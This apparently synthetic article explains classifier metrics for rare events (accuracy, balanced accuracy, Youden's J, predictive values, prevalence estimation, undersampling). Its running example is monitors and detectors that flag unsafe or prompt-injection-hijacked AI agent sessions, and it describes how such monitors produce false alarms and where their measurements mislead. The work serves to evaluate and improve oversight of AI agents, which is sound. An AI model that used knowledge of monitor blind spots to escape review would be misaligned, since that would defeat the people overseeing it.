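# Performance metrics for classifiers of rare events, and the effects of undersampling

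## Rare positives and the four counts behind every measure

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. A blood test can separate patients who have a disease from those who do not, and a program can separate fraudulent card payments from honest ones. Often the class people want to find is rare, as when doctors screen for an uncommon cancer, toxicologists search a large library for a few harmful compounds, banks look for fraud, or engineers look for network intrusions. More recently, companies have begun monitoring AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, file systems and web browsers. Most of what agents do is harmless, and the companies that run them want to find the few harmful sessions.

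A positive is a case of the rare event sought, even when that event is undesirable, such as a tumour or an unsafe session with an AI agent. A negative is any other case. Prevalence, written π, is the share of positives among the cases the classifier is given. Some studies assign the labels differently. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, takes safety as the class of interest, so its positives are the safe sessions. Readers who compare studies need to check first which class is labelled positive, because several common measures change value when the labels are swapped.

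### Scores, thresholds and true labels

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a direct yes or no. The score is higher the more the case resembles a positive. The user chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores at or above it. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags both, and with a threshold of 0.95 it flags only the first.

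Detectors for AI agents can work in the same way. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies attacks in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent starts to act for the attacker. The detector gives the record of each finished session one score, and flagged sessions go to a human analyst. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a roughly similar monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents. The monitor reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people.

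To evaluate a classifier, someone has to compare its flags with labels that record which cases were really positive. These labels can be wrong. AgentDojo, one of the two collections of agent sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used, includes attacks whose only aim is to stop the agent from finishing its task. It labels those sessions as compromised whenever the task was left unfinished, so an agent that failed for an unrelated reason would also count as hijacked. Only 101 of the 2,294 compromised sessions come from attacks of this type, but when positives are few, a handful of wrong labels can change a result.

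### The confusion matrix

Suppose that a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and that 100 of them are unsafe, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its detector flags 90% of the unsafe sessions and 1% of the safe ones. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. Each session then falls into one of four groups:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
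| **Safe** | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

A true positive is an unsafe session that the detector flagged, and a false negative, or miss, is an unsafe session that it didn't flag. A false positive, or false alarm, is a safe session that it flagged, and a true negative is a safe session that it didn't flag. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix because it shows how often the classifier confuses one class with the other. Its layout varies. Google puts the true classes in the columns, while *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) puts them in the rows, as above. The paper derives 22 measures from these four counts, and nearly all the disagreement about how to judge a classifier is about which counts to divide by which.

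The false positives outnumber the true positives because the 1% rate applies to 99,900 safe sessions, whereas the 90% rate applies to only 100 unsafe ones. An analyst who opened all 1,089 flagged sessions would find that about one in twelve was unsafe, a proportion known as the positive predictive value. Existing monitors also produce many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* puts the share of alarms that fell on safe sessions at between 39.4% and 57.9% across mainstream monitors. These percentages depend on how common unsafe sessions were in the data as well as on the monitors, so they do not apply to a company with a different prevalence.

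The counts also depend on how one defines a case. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, uses a language model to check at every step of a session whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It flags the session if it flags any step. A long and entirely safe session therefore offers many chances for a false alarm, and the error rate per step would be much lower than the error rate per session.

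Raising the threshold moves cases from the flagged column of the table to the unflagged one. False positives fall and true negatives rise, but true positives usually fall too, and false negatives rise. Baygin and colleagues give a synthetic example with 2,000 cases, 200 of them positive. The rates they report imply 190 true positives and 348 false positives at a threshold of 0.280, and 156 and 67 for the same scores at 0.568. The higher threshold removes 281 false alarms but adds 34 misses. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

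### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, or true positives plus true negatives divided by the total. For the detector above it is (90 + 98,901) / 100,000, or 98.99%. A rule that never flags anything is wrong about the 100 unsafe sessions and right about the other 99,900. Its accuracy is therefore 99.9%, higher than the detector's, even though it catches no unsafe sessions.

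This result, often called the accuracy paradox, has been familiar to weather forecasters since the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early case. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Gilbert said the error was to assume that the two kinds of forecast were equally difficult, when tornadoes were very rare. Finley's forecasts for some districts were 100% correct for the whole period, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research collaboration CAWCR, but a forecaster can reach that figure in a district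 with no tornadoes by never predicting one.

Finley's forecasts still had some value. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and he predicted 28 of them, while the constant forecast would have predicted none. His labels were also less reliable than the percentages suggest. He conceded that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so some tornadoes may have been recorded as "no tornado".

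The reason for the paradox is visible once accuracy is written in terms of prevalence, as Baygin and colleagues do:

accuracy = π × (share of positives flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives not flagged)

Accuracy is thus a weighted average in which each class counts in proportion to its size. In the example, this is 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98991. Because unsafe sessions have a weight of only 0.001, finding all 100 of them instead of 90 would raise the detector's accuracy from 98.99% to 99.00%, a difference that would be lost to rounding in most published tables. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) notes that a model can reach high accuracy simply by favouring the larger class.

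There is an exact condition for when a classifier beats the rule that never flags. Relative to that rule, each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive takes one away. The classifier therefore has the higher accuracy only if its true positives outnumber its false positives. The same comparison applies to Finley's forecasts, to a synthetic screening example from Baygin and colleagues and to the agent sessions:

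| Case | Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1.8% | 28 | 72 | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Screening model of Baygin and colleagues | 1.0% | 80 | 495 | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| Agent sessions | 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 98.99% | 99.9% |

To match the rule's 99.9% accuracy while still finding 90 unsafe sessions, the agent detector would have to cut its false alarms from 999 to 90, flagging about 0.09% of safe sessions instead of 1%. A very good detector might manage that. But a detector that found only 50 of the unsafe sessions and raised 50 false alarms would also have an accuracy of exactly 99.9%, so we can infer little from a tie with the rule about how many unsafe sessions a detector misses.

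Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. The detector makes 10 misses and 999 false alarms, while the rule makes 100 misses and no false alarms. Using the detector therefore avoids 90 misses and adds 999 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about eleven times the harm of a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if a missed unsafe session means stolen data and a false alarm means a few minutes of an analyst's time. Measures such as balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, avoid the problem of class size, but they also assume how the harms of the two kinds of error compare.

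### Training data, test data and undersampling

Developers fit most modern classifiers to a training set of labelled cases. They then count the four outcomes on a test set of cases not used in the fitting, because a classifier can fit peculiarities of its training cases that do not recur elsewhere.

Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector can flag a smaller share of the positives in test data than in training data. They split AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, into 8,775 sessions for training, 1,880 for validation and 1,881 for testing. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the positives in the training set. On the test set, one detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, flagged only 68.2% of the positives. Measuring it on its training data would have overstated the share of positives it finds, even though both sets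 came from the same source.

When positives are very rare, developers often change the class mix before training. Undersampling drops a random part of the majority class and keeps every minority case. According to the software guide *under sampling*, it typically cuts the majority to the size of the minority. In the example, this would leave 100 unsafe and 100 safe sessions, a sampling rate β of about 0.001.

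Undersampling the training set produces a different classifier, which may give different scores to the same sessions. Undersampling the test set leaves the classifier as it was and changes the measurement. Suppose the company keeps its detector and tests it on all 100 unsafe sessions and a random 100 of the safe ones. It should expect 90 true positives and about one false positive, for an accuracy of 94.5%. The rule that never flags anything now has an accuracy of 50%. The detector's accuracy has dropped by more than four points and gone from below the rule's to far above it, although neither the detector nor the sessions it will classify in use have changed.

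For this reason the usual advice is to resample only the training data. tidymodels' *common pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a set of data-analysis tools, describes software that by default skips resampling when a user applies a trained model to new cases. imbalanced-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* gives the same advice and demonstrates it with census data in which about 1% of people had high incomes. When its developers undersampled the whole data set before splitting it, they measured a balanced accuracy of 0.724, but the same classifiers reached only 0.698 on data held out beforehand. When they undersampled only the training part of each split, the two figures were 0.732 and 0.727. The developers attribute the first gap to information passing from test cases into training, but the evidence is thin because the gap of 0.026 is smaller than the spread of 0.042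 between their repeated splits. Even without such a leak, there is reason to leave the test set unsampled, because only a test set with the class mix of real use shows directly how many false alarms to expect there.

Studies of agent monitors seldom meet that standard. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of these monitors and found that, in test sets containing both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. They expect successful hijacks to be a small share of the sessions a real security team reviews, though nobody knows how small.

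## Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Because few test sets have the class mix that a detector will meet in use, researchers often prefer measures that do not depend on the mix. The simplest are rates within one class. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

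sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

In the example of 100,000 agent sessions, the detector's sensitivity is 90 / 100, or 0.90, and its specificity is 98,901 / 99,900, or 0.99. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity, or 0.01 here.

Sensitivity is calculated only from the unsafe sessions, and specificity only from the safe ones. Keeping only a random 100 of the safe sessions in the test set therefore changes neither rate, although it lowered the detector's accuracy. About one false positive among 100 safe sessions still gives a specificity of 0.99, and sensitivity stays the same because the unsafe sessions have not changed. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on medical tests, illustrates this with 500,000 simulated tables in which prevalence varies but sensitivity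 and specificity do not.

Dropping safe sessions leaves specificity unchanged only if they are dropped at random. If the company kept the safe sessions that looked most suspicious, specificity would probably fall. Similarly, a test that detects advanced tumours more easily than early ones will have a lower sensitivity in a screening programme than in a cancer hospital. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, write that sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier completely, but this is true only if the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same.

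### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Two rates are awkward for ranking classifiers, since one classifier may have the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity. Balanced accuracy is their mean:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A classifier that ignores its input and flags a share r of cases at random has a sensitivity of r and a specificity of 1 − r. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.5, whatever r is. A classifier that never flags anything also has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1.

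Sontrop, Verhaegh and colleagues (2011), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Subtype-Specific Breast Cancer Event Prediction*, reported balanced accuracy partly for this reason. Among their 892 tumours, 13% of the luminal A subtype and 36% of the basal subtype had a poor prognosis. A rule that always predicted a good prognosis would be 87% accurate for luminal A and 64% accurate for basal, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 for both because it cannot tell good prognoses from poor ones.

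Youden's J contains the same information on a different scale:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = sensitivity − FPR

J is 0 for a random classifier and 1 for a perfect one, and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2. The logician C. S. Peirce published the formula for J in *Science* in November 1884, in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. According to Murphy, Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made a share i of the predictions and a random guesser made the rest. If the guesser predicts a tornado with probability g whatever the weather, sensitivity is i + (1 − i)g and the false-positive rate is (1 − i)g. Subtracting the second from the first gives J, which equals i, Peirce's measure of success. Finley's J is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.761. The constant forecast of "no tornado", which beat Finley on accuracy, has a J of 0.

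W. J. Youden proposed the same quantity for medical tests in 1950, in the journal *Cancer*. Meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score, and David Powers introduced it again in 2003 as "bookmaker informedness". Chicco and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Brodersen and colleagues with describing the advantages of balanced accuracy over plain accuracy.

### Accuracy recomputed at 50% prevalence

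Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, prove that balanced accuracy is ordinary accuracy recalculated for a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. They work on models that predict from a compound's structure whether it is toxic or otherwise active. Their proof starts by writing the four counts in terms of the two rates, the prevalence π and the number of cases N:

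TP = sensitivity × π × N

FN = (1 − sensitivity) × π × N

TN = specificity × (1 − π) × N

FP = (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × N

Adding the first and third lines and dividing by N gives accuracy as the weighted average from earlier, with weight π on sensitivity and 1 − π on specificity. At π = 0.5, accuracy is the mean of the two rates, which completes the proof. If the two rates are fixed, accuracy changes linearly with π, from the specificity when almost no cases are positive to the sensitivity when almost all are. It stays constant only if the two rates are equal.

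The authors apply the same method to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the true classes and the classifier's flags. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Many researchers use it for unequal classes, but it too depends on prevalence. If b is the share of all cases that the classifier flags, Chicco and colleagues show that

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / b(1 − b)]

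Setting π to 0.5 gives what Guesné and colleagues call the balanced MCC:

balanced MCC = J / √[1 − (sensitivity − specificity)²]

They constructed an example to show why this matters. A model has lower sensitivity and lower specificity on an external test set than on an internal one, yet its accuracy and MCC are higher, because positives make up 90% of one set and 60% of the other. The figures from another of their synthetic cases, arranged as two tests of one model, produce the same reversal:

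| | First test, 90% positive | Second test, 60% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| Specificity | 0.890 | 0.850 |
| Accuracy | 0.728 | 0.748 |
| MCC | 0.377 | 0.520 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Balanced MCC | 0.610 | 0.538 |

The model does worse on both classes in the second test. Both balanced measures fall, as they should, but accuracy and the MCC rise, so someone who looked only at either of those would conclude that the model had improved.

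Chicco and colleagues nevertheless prefer the ordinary MCC as a single measure, because it is high only when the classifier is right about most of the cases it flags and most of the cases in each class. They concede that the MCC is a poor guide to performance in real use if the prevalence in the test set is arbitrary, as when researchers choose how many healthy controls to recruit. Balanced accuracy is then the safer basis for comparison. When the real prevalence is known, however, balanced accuracy discards information the user needs, because it treats the prevalence as 50%.

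### The costs behind a threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a miss. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

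p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the user should flag cases with a probability above 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the cut-off is 1%. These cut-offs require calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the cases given a probability of 1% should be positive.

Balanced accuracy is highest when the classifier flags every case whose probability of being positive, p, exceeds the proportion of positives, π. Of N cases, πN are positive and (1 − π)N are negative, so flagging a case raises expected sensitivity by p / (πN) and lowers expected specificity by (1 − p) / ((1 − π)N). The gain exceeds the loss when p / π > (1 − p) / (1 − π), which simplifies to p > π.

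The two cut-offs coincide when c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / π. At a prevalence of 0.1% that ratio is 999, so anyone who sets a threshold by maximising balanced accuracy or J is treating one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) reaches the same result for medical tests. At a prevalence of 25%, maximising J gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms, and at 75% it gives one false alarm the same weight as three missed patients. Smits doubts that doctors' priorities change with prevalence in this way. An oncologist is unlikely to think a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women because more men have the disease.

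Youden wrote that his index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. J does weight the two error rates equally, but it weights individual errors equally only at 50% prevalence. In the agent example, one percentage point of sensitivity is one unsafe session and one percentage point of specificity is 999 safe ones, yet both change J by the same amount. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* notes that Youden also discussed when each kind of error does more harm, and describes the choice between them as a clinical decision.

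*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalised Youden index that includes the costs of errors. It is sensitivity + R × specificity, where R is (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π, c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and π is the prevalence. The ordinary index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which corresponds to R = 1. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and prevalence is 0.1%, R is about 10, so a point of specificity should count about ten times as much as a point of sensitivity.

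Some researchers regard the heavy weight on misses as an advantage. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only established measure of skill suitable for forecasting rare and severe events such as avalanches. They compare two sets of forecasts with the same accuracy, 98.8%. The set with five false alarms and one miss has a Peirce score of 0.823, and the set with one false alarm and five misses has a score of 0.498, which fits the view that missing a disaster is worse than a needless warning. But the weight depends only on the event's prevalence, so a harmless event that was equally rare would get the same weight. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would be a liability for severe events that are common.

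### Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy

Suppose the company can choose between its present detector, A, and a second one, B, with the two rates reversed. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.945. The table shows what each would do in the 100,000 sessions, with total costs measured in false alarms:

| | Detector A | Detector B | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 |
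| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.5 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | 1,999 | 10,090 | 10,000 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 2,000 false alarms | 20,999 | 11,990 | 200,000 |

Detector B finds nine more unsafe sessions than detector A and raises 8,991 more false alarms, or 999 for each additional find. If analysts spend five minutes on each flagged session, reviewing A's flags takes about 91 hours and reviewing B's takes about 841. When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, B is slightly worse than having no detector, despite a balanced accuracy close to 0.95. B is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 999 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable if a single missed session could cause a catastrophe, but the company has to make that judgement and should also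 check that it has enough analysts to handle the alarms.

The balanced MCC is also the same for both detectors, at 0.89, because swapping sensitivity and specificity leaves its formula unchanged. The ordinary MCC at 0.1% prevalence is 0.27 for A and 0.09 for B. This gap reflects the difference in false alarms, but the ordinary MCC does not take the company's costs into account.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle raised this alarm-load objection in 1885, soon after the measure was introduced, complaining that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled". Ebert and Milne reply that a forecaster's task is to match predictions to the world, so the events that actually occurred should be the standard. That is a reasonable account of forecasting skill, but it doesn't help a security team that has to read 10,089 flagged sessions to find 99 unsafe ones.

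The objection is weaker when a false alarm has only minor consequences. Smits defends J for screening in which a positive result means only a visit to a doctor. For AI agents, a comparable case would be a first filter that is cheap to run and passes flagged sessions to a more accurate automated check, so that people review only the sessions flagged by both.

### Choosing a judge to compare language models

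Classifiers are sometimes used to compare rates rather than to act on individual flags. For example, developers comparing language models often want to know how frequently each one breaks a safety policy. They give the models the same prompts, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response. In the position paper *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, argue that developers should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a "golden set" of responses with trusted labels.

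The argument rests first on the purpose of the judge, which is to estimate prevalence so that developers can compare models. If a model truly violates the policy in a share x of its responses, the judge will report a share

y = sensitivity × x + FPR × (1 − x)

The next premise is that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Subtracting the equation for one model from the equation for another then gives

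difference in y = J × difference in x

A judge with a J of 0.6 would shrink a true gap of five percentage points to a measured gap of three. A higher J preserves more of the gap, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

The paper adds three requirements for a measure of judges. It should not depend on the class mix of the golden set, it should not change when the positive and negative labels are swapped, and it should reflect performance on both classes. Accuracy depends on the class mix. So does the F1 score, calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which also ignores true negatives and changes when the labels are swapped.

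The choice of metric can change which judge ranks higher. In one example, two judges were tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. The first missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

The algebra is correct, but a larger measured gap is not always easier to detect, because the measurements are noisy. The sampling variance of a measured share y is y(1 − y) / n for n responses, so false positives add noise even though their average effect cancels out of the difference. For example, of two other judges from the same paper, one has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has 0.20 and 1.00. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first, at 0.61 compared with 0.60. Yet the first judge would need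 about 29% more responses than the second to distinguish models with true violation rates of 20% and 25% equally reliably. The effect is larger for rare behaviour. Detectors A and B have the same J, but B would need about eight times as many sessions as A to distinguish a prevalence of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios with sampling noise, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This supports balanced accuracy as a general default. But the simulated violation rates ran from 1% to 50%, and the judges' sensitivities and false-positive rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. The result is weak evidence about how to choose between two good judges of a behaviour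 that occurs once in a thousand responses.

Equal error rates across models are also a strong assumption, as the paper acknowledges, because language-model judges can favour the output of related models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 0.1% of responses, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 has a false-positive rate of 1% on one and 1.5% on the other. The judge would flag about 1.1% of the first model's responses and 1.6% of the second's. This gap is five times the true rate of misbehaviour and comes entirely from the difference in false-positive rates.

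Estimating how often one model misbehaves is even harder, because the false positives no longer cancel out. Rearranging the equation for y gives x = (y − FPR) / J. If detector A flags 1.089% of sessions, using its true error rates gives a prevalence of 0.1%. If the company believed the false-positive rate was 0.9% rather than 1%, it would estimate 0.21%, more than double the true figure. Estimating prevalence therefore requires a very precise measurement of the false-positive rate, even when balanced accuracy is high.

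The argument for balanced accuracy is therefore strongest when the behaviour is fairly common, the judge's errors are similar across models and only the totals matter. It does not apply to a monitor whose flags people must review. Collot and colleagues themselves warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false positives. In their golden set, choosing the first judge over the second meant four extra false alarms for each additional violation found. If the same two judges monitored the 100,000 agent sessions with unchanged error rates, choosing the first would mean about 360 extra false alarms for each additional unsafe session found.

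## Predictive values, prevalence and precision-recall curves

An analyst who opens a flagged session wants to know how likely it is to be unsafe. Sensitivity doesn't answer this, because it is a share of the unsafe sessions and not of the flagged ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are negative:

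PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

NPV = TN / (TN + FN)

Machine-learning papers usually call PPV "precision". For the detector in the running example, PPV is 90 / 1,089, or 8.3%, and NPV is 98,901 / 98,911, or 99.99%.

### From error rates to predictive values

Both values follow from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence by Bayes' rule. The probability that a session is unsafe and flagged is sensitivity × π. The probability that it is safe and flagged is FPR × (1 − π). The sum of the two is the flag rate, and PPV is the first divided by that sum. The same steps for unflagged sessions give NPV:

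PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

NPV = specificity × (1 − π) / [specificity × (1 − π) + (1 − sensitivity) × π]

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives these formulas for medical and veterinary tests. The first is easier to use when written in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × sensitivity / FPR

The last factor, sensitivity / FPR, is the positive likelihood ratio. It is 90 here because the detector flags 90% of unsafe sessions and 1% of safe ones. A flag therefore raises the odds that a session is unsafe from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11.

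The likelihood ratio stays the same when prevalence changes, but PPV does not:

| Prevalence | PPV | False alarms per unsafe session found | NPV | Share safe before any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 | 90.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 99.90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 | 99.999% | 99.99% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.945 in every row. When positives are rare, PPV is roughly the likelihood ratio times the prevalence, so a tenfold fall in prevalence cuts PPV almost tenfold.

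A detector that is right about 99% of safe sessions can still be wrong about most of its flags when unsafe sessions are rare. Assuming otherwise ignores how common the event was to begin with, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing measures for medical image analysis, gives an example with nearly the same rates as the agent detector. A classifier finds 10 of 11 positives and raises 100 false alarms among 10,100 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95 and its PPV is 0.09. If this were a breast cancer screening programme, more than 90% of the resulting biopsies would be unnecessary.

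The odds form also shows how much a second check can help. If two checks make their errors independently within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two checks as good as the agent detector would have a combined ratio of 8,100, and a session flagged by both would have an 89% probability of being unsafe. Sensitivity would fall to 0.81, since both checks have to flag the session. But independence is hard to achieve. Running the same detector twice adds nothing if it repeats its mistakes, and two language models may well flag the same harmless sessions.

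The NPV of 99.99% is only slightly higher than the 99.9% that a detector flagging sessions at random would have, because 99.9% of all sessions are safe. Comparing the risks is more informative. The chance that a session is unsafe falls from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 9,900 if the detector doesn't flag it. This tenfold reduction mostly reflects the sensitivity, since the detector misses one unsafe session in ten.

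### The false-positive rate a target requires

A team that wants a certain PPV can solve the odds equation for the false-positive rate:

FPR = sensitivity × π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90, a PPV of 50% requires an FPR of about 0.0009, or one false alarm for every 1,110 safe sessions. A PPV of 90% requires an FPR of about 0.0001. This detector's FPR is 0.01, which is about 11 times the rate required for a PPV of 50% and 100 times the rate required for 90%.

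Better sensitivity would barely improve PPV. If the detector found every unsafe session at its present FPR, PPV would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.001 with sensitivity unchanged would raise PPV to 47%.

The right target depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If that is acceptable for surgery, eleven wasted five-minute reviews for each unsafe session found do not seem excessive.

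The 10% applies to the least likely patient who still gets the operation, whereas PPV is an average over everyone flagged. A detector with a PPV of 8.3% may therefore raise some flags that are very likely to be right and many that are not worth reading. A team can check this by calculating PPV separately for high-scoring and low-scoring flags.

### Estimating an unknown prevalence

All these calculations need a prevalence, and for unsafe agent sessions nobody knows it. The usual way to estimate it from a detector's flags is the formula that W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978:

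estimated prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

This is the rearranged equation from the discussion of language-model judges, where underestimating the FPR by 0.1 percentage points more than doubled the estimate. Overestimating it is worse because it can make the estimate negative. If the company believed the FPR was 1.1%, its flag rate of 1.089% would give an estimate of −0.01%. In general, each error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR moves the estimate by about 0.11 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself.

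Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, note that a negative prevalence estimate means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed flag rate. In their example, a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 among 221 people with HIV and a specificity of 0.969 among 32 people without it. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence from zero to almost 10%.

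Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 people without HIV, only one of whom had a false positive. This is visible in the formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = [y(1 − y) / n + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × x² / m + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)² / r] / J²

Here y is the flag rate among n cases, x is the estimated prevalence, J is Youden's index, and m and r are the numbers of known positives and known negatives in the validation study. For a rare event x² is tiny, so the middle term adds little to the variance. The last term does not shrink as x falls, and in the HIV example it accounts for about 80% of the variance.

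The same problem is severe for the agent detector. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the company would need about 312,000 sessions known to be safe to measure the FPR, even with unlimited monitored sessions and a perfectly known sensitivity. It could get the same standard error by having people label about 25,000 randomly chosen sessions and counting the unsafe ones. For rare events, the correction therefore makes sense only if known negatives are much cheaper to obtain than labels on random cases.

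A company whose analysts already review every flag can also estimate the number of unsafe sessions by dividing the number of correct flags by the sensitivity. In the example, 90 confirmed sessions divided by 0.90 gives 100. The company doesn't need the FPR for this calculation, but it still has to know the sensitivity, which may be harder to measure.

### When the error rates change too

The PPV table and the Rogan-Gladen formula both assume that the distribution of scores within each class does not change with prevalence. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, gives constant test characteristics as the condition for the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

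Random sampling within each class keeps the error rates constant, but they may well change when the population itself changes. Suppose that an attack campaign adds 900 unsafe sessions to the usual 100, and that the detector catches only half of the new ones. Prevalence rises to 1% and sensitivity falls to 0.54. The PPV is then about 35%, not the 47.6% that the table gives for that prevalence. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates would put the prevalence at 0.6%.

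The safe sessions can also change. If customers start using agents for system administration, safe sessions may contain many more commands that look like an attack. If the FPR doubled to 2% while prevalence stayed at 0.1%, PPV would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. A table like the one above therefore shows roughly how strongly PPV depends on prevalence, but a team should measure the error rates again whenever the kinds of sessions change.

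### Curves over all thresholds

So far the detector has had one threshold. To see how performance depends on the threshold, researchers vary it and plot the results. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity.

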